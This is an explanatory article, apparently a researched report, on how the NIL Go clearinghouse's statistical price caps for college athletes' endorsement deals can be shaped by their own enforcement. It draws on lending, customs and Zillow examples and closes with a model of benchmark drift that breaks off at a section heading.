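# Automated fair-value enforcement and the market data it benchmarks against

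## How can a price check change the prices it is checked against?

Under a fair-value check, an authority approves a transaction only if its price is close to that of similar transactions. Customs officers check the prices of goods that pass between related companies, and tax authorities need a fair value for the property in an estate. Since 2025 the College Sports Commission, which US college sports set up after a lawsuit settlement, has checked endorsement contracts that pay college athletes for the use of their name, image and likeness (NIL). In July and August 2026 it cleared contracts worth more than $227 million, according to the Associated Press' *In a major increase, CSC clears more than $227M worth of NIL deals* (2026).

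Some checkers now make the comparison with a statistical model, which they build from recorded market prices and update as new prices arrive. Their approvals and rejections influence which prices are recorded, so the model's estimate of the market partly reflects the checker's own earlier decisions. Researchers call this a feedback loop, in which a system's decisions change the data it uses to make later ones.

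In a hypothetical case, a car dealer agrees to pay a college volleyball player $24,000 for six promotional videos. The dealer donates to her university, so the contract has to pass a check. The checker holds records of ten similar contracts with an average price of $16,000 and approves contracts up to 25 percent above that average, or $20,000. It rejects this one. The dealer and the player resubmit the contract at $20,000, and the checker approves it and adds it to the record. At the next update, the average of the eleven contracts is $16,364 and the limit rises to $20,455. Without a check, the eleventh contract would have been recorded at $24,000, making the average $16,727 and the limit $20,909, so the rejection lowered the limit for the next athlete.

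In this example, each recorded contract is a comparable, meaning a recorded transaction used as evidence of what a similar one should cost. The benchmark is the checker's estimate of a fair price, or a range of fair prices, based on its comparables. Here it is their average. The acceptance range is the set of prices the checker will approve, and its upper end is the cap.

The benchmark usually tries to estimate fair market value, the price that informed, unrelated and unpressured parties would agree on. The estate-tax rule in the US *Federal Regulations* defines it as the price between a willing buyer and a willing seller, both reasonably informed and neither compelled to trade, and excludes forced-sale prices. A 2001 joint glossary from the American Society of Appraisers and four other professional bodies adds that the two must deal at arm's length in "an open and unrestricted market". The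 rewritten volleyball contract fits these definitions badly. Nobody forced the dealer to buy, so the contract may satisfy the tax rule on that point, but a market in which a checker rejects every price above $20,000 is hardly unrestricted. The checker still records the $20,000 as evidence of what the market pays.

The hypothetical checker adds every contract it approves to its own comparables. Real checkers can be more selective. NIL Go, the College Sports Commission's clearinghouse, adds data about once a quarter from cleared deals whose payers have no tie to the athlete's school, according to the commission's *Update on NIL Deal Review and Agent Agreements* (2026). Any feedback loop there must therefore be less direct.

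### Four channels from enforcement to data

Enforcement can change the record in at least four ways. Parties may abandon a rejected deal, cut its price to the cap, bargain towards a cap they already know, or hide the real terms from the checker. The table shows how each would change the invented record of ten contracts, with the unchecked deal first for comparison.

| What the parties do | What enters the record | New benchmark | New cap |
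|---|---|---|---|
| Sign at $24,000, with no check | $24,000 | $16,727 | $20,909 |
| Give up after the rejection | Nothing | $16,000 | $20,000 |
| Reprice to the cap | $20,000 | $16,364 | $20,455 |
| Raise a different deal, otherwise worth $14,000, to the cap | $20,000 | $16,364 | $20,455 |
| Split the work into two contracts of $12,000 | $12,000 twice | $15,333 | $19,167 |

An abandoned deal leaves no transaction record of the price the two parties had agreed on. Statisticians call this problem selective labels, meaning that outcomes are visible only for approved cases. *A Classification of Feedback Loops* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) gives lending as an example, since a lender finds out whether an applicant would repay only by making the loan. A price checker, unlike a lender, reads the contract price before refusing it, so it loses the information only if it leaves refused contracts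 out of its comparables. The reason to leave them out is that the checker has rated their prices unfair.

When parties reprice a deal to pass a check, the market record gains a price that the check influenced. Pagan and colleagues call the general pattern an outcome feedback loop, in which a decision changes the outcome before anyone observes it. In their example, a lender charges a risky borrower a higher rate and thereby makes default more likely. The College Sports Commission's first report, covering June 11 to August 31, 2025, lists 332 college athletes' deals that the commission declined to clear and 75 resubmissions, according to the National Law Review's *CSC's First NIL Report Reveals $80 Million in NIL Deals* (2025). Most of the problems concerned reporting errors or the lack of a valid business purpose. The figures show that parties resubmit refused deals, but not how many do so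 at a lower price.

Bargaining can move prices towards the cap even if no price is rejected. The best evidence comes from lending, where legislatures publish the cap. Colorado limited the charge on a payday loan, a small advance against the borrower's next paycheck, to 20 percent of the first $300 and 7.5 percent of any amount between $300 and $500. DeYoung and Phillips (2009), in *Payday Loan Pricing*, examined 35,098 of these loans from 2000 to 2006, the years just after the limit took effect. At first charges varied below the limit and were lower where more lenders competed. Over time they moved towards the limit, and the effect of competition faded. DeYoung and Phillips think this is consistent with implicit collusion, because the legal maximum was an obvious price for lenders to expect their rivals to charge. Knittel and Stango (2003), in *Price Ceilings as Focal Points for Tacit Collusion*,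 reached a similar conclusion about credit cards in the early 1980s, when banks appear to have coordinated on charging the state interest ceiling where competition would have kept rates lower.

Laboratory markets have not reproduced the effect. *Collusion through price ceilings?* used markets designed to make it as likely as possible, and still found collusion no more common with a ceiling than without one. A cap that draws lower prices up towards it also does not necessarily raise prices overall, because it can hold down prices that would otherwise be above it. Pew's *How State Rate Limits Affect Payday Loan Prices* (2014) found that the four largest payday lenders priced at or near each state's maximum, yet borrowers in the states with no cap paid the most, more than double the price in several capped states.

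Endorsement deals differ from loans in two ways. Colluding lenders gain at the borrower's expense, but the volleyball player and the dealer are on opposite sides of one contract. A dealer who only wants videos will resist paying more, though one who wants to help the team may not. A legal limit on loans also stays fixed however many loans reach it, while a cap derived from recorded prices rises as deals cluster beneath it. Wider knowledge of the range could strengthen this effect. The Protect College Sports Act, a US Senate bill, would require a database that athletes and agents could use to estimate fair market value, according to the Knight Commission's *Protect College Sports Act of 2026 (S.4668)* (2026). The database would also help athletes spot offers that are too low, which is presumably its purpose.

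Avoidance is the hardest channel to observe because its purpose is to hide something from the checker. Parties may not report a deal at all, or may move value into terms that nobody checks. Lenders under interest ceilings have added annual fees, and stores have raised the price of goods that customers usually bought on credit. In the volleyball case, the dealer could pay the approved $20,000 and lend the player a car. The dealer could also split the contract in two, so that she still receives the full $24,000 but the benchmark falls, because a checker that counts contracts without adjusting for the number of videos records two cheap deals. Some people may stop taking part. Pagan and colleagues cite speech recognition products that work poorly for non-native speakers, who give up using them. The developers then train on native speakers' voices, and the products may get worse for everyone else.

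These channels can leave identical records. The checker may have cut a $20,000 contract from $24,000, or the parties may have raised it from $14,000. The approved prices alone don't show whether enforcement pushed that entry down or up.

### What automation adds

Customs officers practice a version of circular valuation that does not depend on automation. They follow the World Trade Organization's rules for valuing imports, the *Agreement on Implementation of Article VII*. When officers cannot use the price an importer paid, they use the price of identical goods, which the agreement's notes define as a value customs has already accepted. If there are several such values, officers must use the lowest, so a single undervalued shipment that customs accepts could set the value of later ones. Where every other method fails, the notes advise officers to rely as far as possible on "previously determined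 customs values".

Long before machine learning, economists worried that a forecast could change the outcome it predicts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace this concern to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so make itself wrong. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a published price forecast can still come true, provided the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps. Prediction that changes its own outcome is now called performative prediction, and theorists call a model performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data its own use produces.

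A model that values a whole market changes the scale and speed of the problem. When ten people value deals separately, some of their prices are too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel when the prices go into one record. If a single model undervalues volleyball players by 10 percent, it does so in every volleyball deal, and averaging more deals does not remove the error. Malik and Manzoor (2023), in *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?*, make this point about the Zestimate, the home valuation shown on the property website Zillow, which they describe as replacing the judgment of a crowd of buyers and sellers with one correlated signal. They also found that when a home sold for $10,000 more, the estimates for about 25 similar homes rose by $2,000 or more.

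Zillow's Zestimates also influence the home prices they are based on, although nobody has to follow them. Fu, Jin and Liu (2023), in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?*, used Zillow's sudden revisions of its algorithm in 2019 to separate the effect of the estimate from that of the home's real value. A 1 percent higher estimate before listing raised the asking price by 0.733 percent. Given the asking price, a 1 percent higher estimate raised the sale price by a further 0.081 percent. Zillow then updated its estimates from the new prices almost immediately.

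Even so, Fu and colleagues found that errors died out. Each step passed on less error than it received, and averaging over comparable homes let unrelated errors cancel. They checked this against the shock of March 2020, when the US declared a pandemic emergency, and found that the gaps it opened between local markets closed within months. Malik and Manzoor agree that a mistake about one home fades, but in their model sellers' trust in the algorithm compounds. The algorithm's developers measure its accuracy against sale prices it has already influenced, so it looks more accurate than it is. Sellers then rely on it more, and its measured accuracy improves again. In the extreme, prices lose all connection to what buyers would otherwise have paid. That result depends on sellers believing the advertised accuracy and on the platform doing nothing to correct it.

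Both studies concern an estimate that people may ignore. A compulsory cap affects the deals it catches more strongly, because when parties reprice to the cap, lowering it by $1,000 lowers the price by $1,000. The first of the two reasons why Zillow's errors faded is therefore weaker for those deals. Averaging still dilutes each deal's effect, but less so as more of the recorded prices are at the cap.

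### What the benchmark is supposed to measure

Whether any of this counts as a fault depends on what the benchmark is meant to represent. That could be the price in a market without enforcement, the price in a market cleared of sham deals, or a norm that the regulator chooses.

Without enforcement, the price of a college sports sponsorship would include a good deal of money for something other than endorsement. The Great Bend Post's *A left tackle can make $4M in college football, not the NFL* (2026) reports that Dan Moore, a left tackle for the Tennessee Titans, has had only a handful of professional sponsorships, and that for one of them a grill company gave him barbecue tools. Yet talented college linemen can get large sums labeled as sponsorship. A benchmark that accurately tracked those payments would mostly measure what players are paid to play football.

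Once sham deals are removed, a market is closer to what the law means by fair market value. It is also closer to the commission's stated task, which the Associated Press describes as making sure that deals serve a legitimate purpose at fair market value. Customs law has the same aim. Under the WTO agreement, customs officers must accept a price between a related buyer and seller if the relationship did not influence it, which an importer can show by pointing to sales between unrelated parties.

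A price norm can be chosen without estimating the market price. Colorado's legislators, for example, did not have to estimate a fair charge for payday loans before setting a limit. The WTO agreement forbids customs officers to set values this way, ruling out minimum customs values and "arbitrary or fictitious values".

The same repriced contract can make the benchmark too low or too high, depending on the regulator's aim. Suppose the dealer offered $24,000 for the six videos but would have paid only $15,000 to an athlete whose team meant nothing to him, so that $9,000 was a gift to the team. The repriced contract gives a benchmark of $16,364. That is too low if the aim is to match the benchmark without enforcement, $16,727, and too high if the aim is to exclude the gift, which would give $15,909. If the regulator had instead chosen $20,000 as the most that six videos ought to cost, the error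 would be letting the cap rise to $20,455. And if the videos really were worth $24,000 to the dealer, there was no gift to remove, and enforcement lowered an honest price.

A fair-value check is meant to remove sham deals, and it cannot do so without changing the market data. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) offers a medical parallel, in which a hospital predicts that a patient will soon return and prevents the return by arranging extra care. The forecast turns out wrong because the hospital acted on it, which is the result everyone wants. The paper also describes a dispute over whether designers may welcome such influence and use it, or should model it and correct for it. Khosrowi, whose account the paper follows, finds neither view satisfactory, because the first lets the designers' values undermine the model's credibility and the second may throw away real benefits.

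Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways of making a model's errors small: learning, which fits the model to the world as it is, and steering, which moves the world towards the model. Accuracy alone is not enough to tell which a price checker has done. If every approved volleyball contract lies near the benchmark, the checker may have learned the market price, or it may have refused contracts priced far from the benchmark.

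## How does the NIL Go clearinghouse set and update its pay ranges?

The College Sports Commission checks endorsement prices to protect the limit on what schools may pay athletes directly. That limit comes from the settlement of House v. NCAA, which a federal judge approved in June 2025. College athletes had brought the antitrust suit against the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which governs most US college sports, and its richest conferences, the leagues in which schools compete. The settlement lets schools pay athletes directly, up to an annual pool limit. *Potential Antitrust Issues with NIL Go's Algorithmic Determinations* (Ehrlich, Van Dyck and Phillips, 2026) puts the limit for 2025–26 at 22 percent of the average shared revenue of the four richest conferences and Notre Dame. Money from sponsors and donors does not count against the limit, so a school's supporters could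 pay players any amount and call it endorsement. The settlement therefore allows the NCAA and the conferences to ban deals designed to get around the limit.

The four conferences created the commission to apply these rules. The commission hired the accounting firm Deloitte, which built NIL Go, and the clearinghouse opened on June 11, 2025. Athletes in Division I, the top tier of college sports, must report every outside deal worth $600 or more. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *A Year of NIL Go Review*, they must also report smaller deals with the same payer once these total $600. US Representative Lori Trahan pointed out in her *Letter to CSC on Denied NIL Deals* (2025) that an athlete who accepts even a dollar from an uncleared deal risks losing the right to play.

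### How a deal moves through review

Reviewers first check whether the payer is associated with the school. The College Sports Commission's *NIL Deal Flow Report* (2026) defines a payer as associated if the school's athletic department knows, or should know, that it exists in significant part to support the school's teams or to find deals for that school's athletes alone. Payers that the department has asked to help recruit or keep players also count, as do companies that an associated person or entity owns or controls, unless the company is publicly traded. Typical associated payers are boosters, who give money to a team, and collectives, which pool boosters' money to pay athletes. If the payer is not associated, the next two tests do not apply.

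An associated payer needs a valid business purpose, meaning the deal has to promote goods or services offered to the general public for profit. A companion rule forbids "warehousing", or buying the rights to an athlete's name without specifying how the buyer will use them. The commission first said that collectives could not meet the business test because they exist to pay players. Lawyers for the athletes threatened to go to the court's special master, a judge who handles disputes about the settlement, and eleven days later the commission dropped the blanket exclusion. Under the revised guidance, a collective must try to make a profit on the deal itself, according to Bond, Schoeneck & King's *College Sports Commission Revises Guidance on NIL Deals Involving Collectives* (2025).

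The last test is whether the pay is in line with what "similarly situated individuals" with comparable NIL value receive. The settlement excludes athletes at the same school from that comparison, so boosters at one school cannot use their own past payments to justify the next one. Under the NCAA rule quoted in the College Sports Commission's *Final Neutral Arbitration Decision in Playfly-Nebraska Matter* (2026), the clearinghouse determines whether a deal meets the standard.

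Many associated deals are now exempt from the price test. Since July 1, 2026, the College Sports Commission has exempted deals of $15,000 or less until the athlete's associated deals exceed $50,000 in an academic year. From April to June, the thresholds were $2,500 and $15,000. In a June 23, 2026 memo to schools, the commission gave the example of an athlete who submits associated deals for $10,000, $15,000 and $20,000. Only the third faces the price test. The athlete's total is then $45,000, so a fourth deal is exempt only if it is worth $5,000 or less.

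An athlete who sized the contracts carefully could thus collect $50,000 a year from boosters with no price test, although each deal would still need a business purpose. The volleyball player and the car dealer could split their $24,000 into two contracts of $12,000, unless the commission treated them as one. The exemption probably removes the price test for most athletes. Ehrlich and colleagues cite NCAA figures for 2024–25 that put the average disclosed deal at just under $3,000 and the median at just under $700.

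For the deals that remain, Deloitte's model estimates three acceptance ranges for compensation, one for each of what the commission calls pillars: the school's market reach, the athlete's social media reach and the athlete's performance. A deal passes if its price falls within at least one of these ranges, so the highest of the three caps is the effective limit. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model sets the volleyball player's cap at $17,000 for her school's reach, $26,000 for her social media reach and $14,000 for her performance. Her $24,000 contract passes only because of her social media reach.

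The rule also means that an honest deal may still pass on another pillar if the model sets one cap too low, but one cap set too high is enough to let an inflated deal through. Bloomberg Government's *NCAA, Student Athlete Pay Deal Faces Early Fumbles* criticizes the performance pillar because the commission exists to stop payment for athletic performance, yet uses performance to judge what an endorsement is worth. It concedes that playing well can make an athlete's name more valuable to a sponsor.

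A deal that fails all three pillars goes to what the commission calls "additional holistic tests". These can only help the athlete. The commission did not describe them in its memo or explain how much discretion they involve. If the deal fails again, the parties can renegotiate it, abandon it or take it to a neutral arbitrator.

Software and staff share this work, though the commission has not said exactly how they divide it. The model calculates the ranges. Staff gather facts from athletes, sponsors and schools for the tests of association and business purpose, which often depend on information outside the contract, such as who asked the payer to approach the athlete. By September 2026 the commission had 12 employees working full-time on NIL Go, according to the Associated Press. The clearinghouse had resolved 53 percent of deals within a day by the end of October 2025, according to the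 College Sports Commission's *NIL Deal Flow Report* (2025). The commission's *NIL Data Report* (2026) puts the share at 41 percent by the end of June 2026 and attributes the decline to the growing number of associated deals, which need more review.

### Which prices feed the model

Each quarter, the College Sports Commission adds cleared, non-associated deals above $600 to the record, a practice it calls batching. The commission's *Arbitration Involving University of Georgia Student-Athletes Concludes* (2026) dates the practice to the start of the settlement. These deals never face the price test, so they cannot be excluded from the record over price. This design partly breaks the feedback loop.

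The commission's narrower description of the comparables, which excludes associated deals, is more reliable than the one Ehrlich and colleagues give. They write that Deloitte relies heavily on comparisons with similar deals "previously submitted to the clearinghouse", and they don't distinguish associated payers from others. Under that practice, a booster's contract that the parties had cut to the cap could become evidence for the next cap, as in the volleyball example. But their account rests on reporting from the clearinghouse's first months. The commission has since described its practice more exactly, and an arbitrator who examined the model in 2026 also found that it excludes associated deals.

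Under this design, the benchmark in the volleyball example would stay at $16,000 whether the dealer abandoned the contract, cut its price or got it approved in full. But if a national sportswear company with no tie to the school paid the player $24,000, that price would enter the record and raise the average to $16,727. The commission has not disclosed which deals the model started from in June 2025, before any deals had cleared.

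### From confidence to prediction intervals

In early July 2026 the commission switched the model's ranges from confidence intervals to prediction intervals. A confidence interval shows how precisely the comparables estimate an average price, while a prediction interval shows where a single new price is likely to fall.

The upper bound depends heavily on which type of interval is used. Suppose the model has 100 comparables with an average price of $10,000 and a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of $4,000. The uncertainty about the average is $4,000 / √100, or $400, so a 95 percent confidence interval for the average has an upper bound of $10,000 + 1.98 × $400, or about $10,800. A 95 percent prediction interval also allows for the spread of individual prices, so its upper bound is $10,000 + 1.98 × $4,000 × √(1 + 1/100), or about $18,000.

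If prices follow a bell curve, about 42 percent of deals just like the comparables would cost more than $10,800 and fail the first test. Only 2 or 3 percent would fail the second. The first test also becomes harsher as records accumulate, even if nothing in the market changes:

| Comparables | Cap from confidence interval | Ordinary deals above that cap | Cap from prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
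| 100 | $10,800 | 42% | $18,000 |
| 400 | $10,400 | 46% | $17,900 |
| 10,000 | $10,100 | 49% | $17,800 |

With enough data the confidence interval shrinks to the average itself, and about half of all ordinary deals fail.

The real failure rate was probably lower than 42 percent, because a deal had three chances to pass. If the pillars were unrelated, about 7 percent of ordinary deals in the example would fail all three (0.42 × 0.42 × 0.42). A popular athlete at a well-known school tends to do well on several pillars, so the rate would lie between 7 and 42 percent, and the holistic tests could lower it further. Real endorsement prices are also far from a bell curve. In the NCAA figures, the average is four times the median because a few very large deals pull it up. Deloitte may correct for this, but it has not published its formula or confidence level.

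The commission stated that it had planned the change since launch and now had enough data to make it. This explanation is partly plausible, because a prediction interval depends on how often unusually high prices occur, which is hard to measure from a small sample. But the commission's reason for the new method, that it suits judging "a single deal", applied equally in June 2025. Until the switch, the commission postponed decisions on deals just above the old cap, but it did not promise to revisit earlier refusals.

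The wider range also leaves more room for disguised pay. In the example, a booster could add $7,000 to a $10,000 endorsement and stay under the new cap, compared with less than $800 under the old one.

### A range that moved

A dispute at the University of Georgia gives a rare view of an update changing a decision. On March 6, 2026, the commission refused two athletes' deals because they fell outside the range, and the athletes went to arbitration. Each deal was worth less than $5,000 and originated with Learfield, which holds the university's multimedia rights, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *2 Georgia student-athletes win their NIL arbitration case* (2026). On May 8, the commission added new comparables to the model, which brought both deals within the range, and the commission cleared them.

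This happened two months before the switch to prediction intervals. More data alone would normally have narrowed a confidence interval, so the new comparables probably had higher or more varied prices than the old ones. This is some evidence against the fear that a price check must keep its own benchmark low, but it doesn't show why the range moved. Ordinary sponsors may have started paying more, or booster money may have entered the comparables through payers not labeled as associated entities.

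The arbitrator closed the case on June 5 because the parties no longer disagreed about the deals. He declined to examine the scope of the commission's authority, according to the Associated Press' *Arbitrator allows Georgia players to receive NIL deals* (2026). The commission reconsidered the deals only because they were still in arbitration, and it does not plan to reopen settled decisions regularly. So an athlete who accepted a similar refusal in March could have lost a deal that the same model would have approved in May.

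### How enforcement can still reach the comparables

Enforcement still affects the comparables mainly through the associated label, which determines both whether a deal faces the price test and whether its price enters the model. The commission adds an inflated price to the comparables if it misses a booster's tie to a school, and excludes a fair one if it labels an ordinary sponsor associated.

In April 2026 lawyers for the athletes asked the special master, Magistrate Judge Nathanael Cousins, to rule that the term "associated entity" can never cover multimedia rights companies, which sell advertising and sponsorship on behalf of athletic departments, or brand sponsors, such as banks, airlines and car dealerships. Morgan Lewis' *Playfly Arbitration Tests Scope of 'Associated Entity' NIL Rules* (2026) summarizes their argument that these businesses deal with many schools for profit, and that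 the commission had wrongly claimed authority over thousands of agreements. The NCAA and the conferences replied that a blanket exclusion would let schools send unlimited money through exempt companies.

Cousins refused the request on June 25, according to Crowell & Moring's *Special Master Denies Motion to Exclude MMRs and Brand Sponsors* (2026). He pointed out that some rights companies had put staff in athletic departments or had paid athletes before finding a sponsor, and held that each case needs its own factual inquiry. The athletes' lawyers intended to appeal. In September, Crowell & Moring's *The CSC Is Investigating* (2026) still warned that further proceedings might limit the commission's authority.

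If Cousins had agreed with the athletes, thousands of contracts might have avoided the price test and, under the batching rule, entered the comparables. The ranges would probably have risen, because associated deals tend to be larger. They made up 63 percent of deals submitted in January and February 2026 but 78 percent of the value, so the average associated deal was worth about twice as much as the average of the others. Some of that gap must come from associated deals going to more famous athletes, so the figures do not show that boosters pay double for the same work.

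The same figures show how little of the market the comparables now cover. Associated deals had made up 44 percent of submissions and 54 percent of their value in the previous two months. The rise coincided with the football transfer window. Bryan Seeley, the commission's chief executive, said he had heard that the designers of NIL Go expected associated deals to be only 10 percent of the total, according to Front Office Sports' *College Sports Commission Says NIL Go System Under Strain* (2026). (The article misreports 78 percent, the share of value, as the share of deals.) At schools in the four richest conferences, where the most money is at stake, payers outside the associated category accounted for only 21 percent of the value submitted, so the model has the fewest direct comparables there.

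Seeley also said that the market "is not a normal organic market", because schools are "manufacturing NIL" for their athletes. He added that schools could do this without an associated entity but mostly were not. But the commission's report on those months warns that many deals with supposedly unassociated payers "increasingly bear the hallmarks" of associated ones. If reviewers catch all of these deals, the only harm is delay, but any they miss will enter the comparables at whatever price the parties chose.

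Some booster money may have gone elsewhere. Collectives spent $1.3 billion in 2024–25, according to a market report that Ehrlich and colleagues cite, while NIL Go cleared $355 million from all kinds of payers in its first year. The comparison is rough because schools can now pay athletes directly and because collectives rushed payments forward, spending 824 percent more in June 2025, just before the first pool limit took effect. The commission has also received reports of schools paying players' agents for "consulting" and the agents passing the money on to players. In October 2026, *Multiple Power Four programs face College Sports Commission investigations* (Talty, 2026) reported that between five and ten schools faced scrutiny over outside arrangements meant to evade the spending limit.

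Only money that reaches athletes through seemingly unassociated payers raises the comparables directly. Displacement could also lower them, because an athlete who has lost a $100,000 booster deal may need the income more and accept less from an ordinary sponsor. Nobody has published evidence of how large either effect is.

Bargaining could also make the prices that feed the model follow the model's own ranges, if agents and brands start to treat those ranges as the going rate, although an unassociated sponsor can ignore them. The payday lenders discussed earlier had a published limit to converge on, whereas NIL Go's ranges are not public and the commission judges a deal only after the athlete submits it. Parties can still learn roughly where the cap lies by resubmitting a refused deal at a lower price. The deal database proposed in section 104 of the U.S. Senate's *Protect College Sports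 Act of 2026* (2026) would give them more information. In college football, however, much of the bargaining seems to happen before anyone consults a range. The College Sports Commission's *Third-Party NIL Rules Reminder* (2026) warned in January that people were promising players outside money to transfer or stay, and planning to work out later how to honor those promises.

Deals that athletes never report are missing from the comparables. The commission has opened several investigations into unreported deals and has so far resolved most of them without penalties. An unassociated sponsor has no price test to avoid, but it may not want its terms in a database that rivals might see, a concern Ehrlich and colleagues attribute to the sports lawyer Darren Heitner. If the missing deals are confidential contracts with big brands, the model will underestimate what the market pays.

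### What the clearance figures count

The College Sports Commission publishes running totals. The first row below is from On3's *NIL Go clears $35.4 million in debut report*, and the rest are from the commission's reports, including its *NIL Deal Flow Report* (2026) for the period through December.

| Launch through | Deals cleared | Value cleared | Deals not cleared | Value not cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
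| August 31, 2025 | 6,090 | $35.42M | 332 | – |
| October 31, 2025 | 12,175 | $87.50M | 394 | $10.01M |
| December 31, 2025 | 17,321 | $127.21M | 524 | $14.94M |
| February 28, 2026 | 21,025 | $166.50M | 711 | $29.30M |
| June 30, 2026 | 34,195 | $355.24M | 1,812 | $89.85M |

Press totals for the first period differ because some articles still carry a figure that the commission announced by mistake. On September 4, 2025, it said it had cleared 8,359 deals worth $79.8 million. The next day it explained that these were all the deals in the system, and that the cleared ones were worth about $35 million. Front Office Sports' *NIL Go Corrects Its Data From $80M in Deals Cleared to $35M* gives the corrected number of deals as about 6,030, slightly below On3's 6,090.

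The commission cleared $227 million in July and August 2026, which raised the total by 64 percent, from $355 million on June 30 to about $582 million. The Associated Press described the $227 million as nearly doubling the value cleared in the commission's entire first year. The AP may have meant to compare it with the $112.89 million cleared in May and June, which is about half as much.

Through June 2026 the commission refused about 5 percent of the deals it decided, but these accounted for 20 percent of the value. The average refused deal was worth about $49,600 and the average cleared deal about $10,400. A price cap could explain this gap, but large contracts from collectives and rights companies could just as easily have failed for lack of a business purpose. Most of the problems in the first report were not about price.

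The commission's totals do not break down refusals by reason, so the number of deals refused over price is unknown. The totals also exclude refused deals that the parties have resubmitted or can still revise, which are the deals most likely to show prices moving down to the cap.

### The backtest and the antitrust case

Before launch, Deloitte tested the model on deals that athletes had signed before the settlement. The model would have refused 70 percent of the deals with collectives and approved 90 percent of those with public companies, according to Ehrlich and colleagues, who cite a reporter's account. The gap could mean that collectives were paying athletes to play football rather than to advertise, but it could also arise if the model learned normal prices from public companies, whatever the collectives were buying. To distinguish these explanations, Deloitte would have needed an independent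 estimate of what the collectives' contracts were worth as advertising. The gap matters in either case because collectives accounted for around 80 percent of deals before the settlement.

Ehrlich and colleagues call the arrangement an explicit price-fixing cartel. Competing schools have agreed to limit what certain payers may give athletes, and they enforce the limit by threatening to exclude athletes and schools that do not comply. The article compares NIL Go with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to competing landlords. The US Justice Department sued RealPage, and the settlement restricts its use of competitors' nonpublic data. NIL Go also collects private contracts from a whole market. In two cases about hotel-pricing software, district courts dismissed the claims partly because hotels could ignore the recommendations. An athlete cannot ignore NIL Go, and the schools' agreement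 is public, so Ehrlich and colleagues think these defenses would fail.

The commission's first argument is that the pool limit would mean little if boosters could pay athletes outside it. Nearly all professional leagues with a salary cap forbid side deals that get around it, but such deals are tempting. In 2024 the Las Vegas tourism authority offered $100,000 to each player on the city's women's basketball team, enough in total to exceed the team's salary cap by 82 percent. The NCAA and the conferences can also argue that the athletes' own lawyers negotiated the settlement and a federal court approved it. The comparison with professional leagues is weaker because players' unions bargained for those leagues' rules, while college athletes have only a class-action settlement. A large part of the legal dispute is over how far that settlement protects the schools from new antitrust suits.

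### An award that left the pay model untested

The first arbitration over NIL Go concerned contracts worth about $7.5 million in total between 18 University of Nebraska football players and Playfly, the university's multimedia rights company. The commission refused the contracts, and on May 11, 2026 the arbitrator upheld the refusal, according to Venable's *The College Sports Commission Wins Its First Major NIL Enforcement Test*. He found that Playfly was associated with the university, in part because the university had listed it as such in 2025 and because Playfly employees worked inside the athletic department. Playfly was also buying the players' rights to sell later to sponsors it had not yet identified, so the contracts failed the business purpose and warehousing rules regardless of price.

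The commission had also argued that the players were probably overpaid by 25 to 30 percent, according to Miller Nash's *What Schools, Athletes, and Brands Should Take from the Playfly-Nebraska NIL Decision*. The arbitrator doubted the model's exclusion of all associated deals from its comparables. He reasoned that a booster's deal the commission has already cleared as a genuine endorsement may be the best comparison for another booster's deal. He also recognized that the exclusion may disadvantage athletes, since associated deals probably pay more. His doubts did not change the result because the players offered no persuasive evidence that their own contracts reflected fair market value.

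The Georgia award a few weeks later did not test the model either, because the commission had already cleared the deals. On June 30, two more deals were in arbitration, and the parties had consolidated them into one case.

The arbitrator's objection is reasonable on fairness grounds, because an athlete with a booster's contract has to justify its price by comparison with deals from payers who have different motives. But following his suggestion would remove the main protection against feedback. Cleared associated deals above the exemption threshold have already passed the price test, so adding them would base future caps partly on prices that earlier caps had allowed.

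## What happens to a benchmark built only from approved prices?

The Nebraska arbitrator wanted the comparables to include some approved booster deals. In the extreme case, a checker would compare new deals only with deals it had already approved. NIL Go doesn't work this way, but a simple model of such a checker shows how far a benchmark can move and in which direction.

Suppose that without enforcement, deal prices are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve. The median price is $10,000 and the standard deviation of the logarithms is 1, so about two-thirds of deals cost between $3,700 and $27,200 and a few cost much more. The checker caps prices at the 90th percentile of its comparables. Its first comparables predate enforcement, so the first cap is $10,000 × e^1.28, or about $36,000. In each round, the parties propose new deals from the same market, and the approved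 ones replace all the old comparables. There are enough deals that chance does not matter.

### When refused deals disappear

If the parties give up on every refused deal, the first round leaves only the cheapest 90 percent of the market in the record. The second cap is the 90th percentile of what remains, which is the 81st percentile of the original market (0.9 × 0.9), or about $24,100. Each round multiplies by 0.9 again, so the nth cap is the 0.9ⁿ quantile of the original market. The last column of the table shows a checker that adds new comparables to its old ones.

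| Cap | Percentile of original market | Cap in dollars | Proposed deals refused | Cap if old comparables stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 90th | $36,000 | 10% | $36,000 |
| 2nd | 81st | $24,100 | 19% | $28,800 |
| 4th | 66th | $14,900 | 34% | $23,700 |
| 7th | 48th | $9,500 | 52% | $20,600 |
| 10th | 35th | $6,800 | 65% | $19,000 |

The seventh cap is below the original median. A $16,000 contract passes under the first three caps and fails under the fourth, although nothing in the market has changed. Yet at every update, 90 percent of the comparables are at or below the new cap, as the checker is designed to ensure. The result is self-confirming drift, in which the benchmark moves away from the price that would hold without enforcement but stays consistent with its own data.

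The percentiles in the table hold for any distribution of prices, but the dollar figures do not. Endorsement prices are more uneven than the model's, so a cap based on them would fall more steeply. The model also assumes that parties keep proposing expensive deals. If they stopped proposing deals they expected to be refused, the caps would follow the same path, but the refusal rate would no longer rise and reveal the drift.

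Whether the checker replaces its comparables at each update matters most. If it keeps them, its record starts with one round of unfiltered prices, and each new batch is a smaller share of the record than the last. The nth cap's percentile is then 10/n percent lower than the previous cap's, so the second is 5 percent lower than the first and the third is 3.3 percent lower than the second. The cap would take more than 500 updates to reach the median, or over a century at NIL Go's pace of four a year.

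*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) summarizes earlier work that found a similar contrast in AI models trained on their own output. Quality degrades without limit when each round's data replace the last, but the damage stays bounded when the data accumulate. Accumulation helps the price checker less, because every new batch lacks its most expensive deals, so the cap never completely stops falling.

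### When refused deals return at the cap

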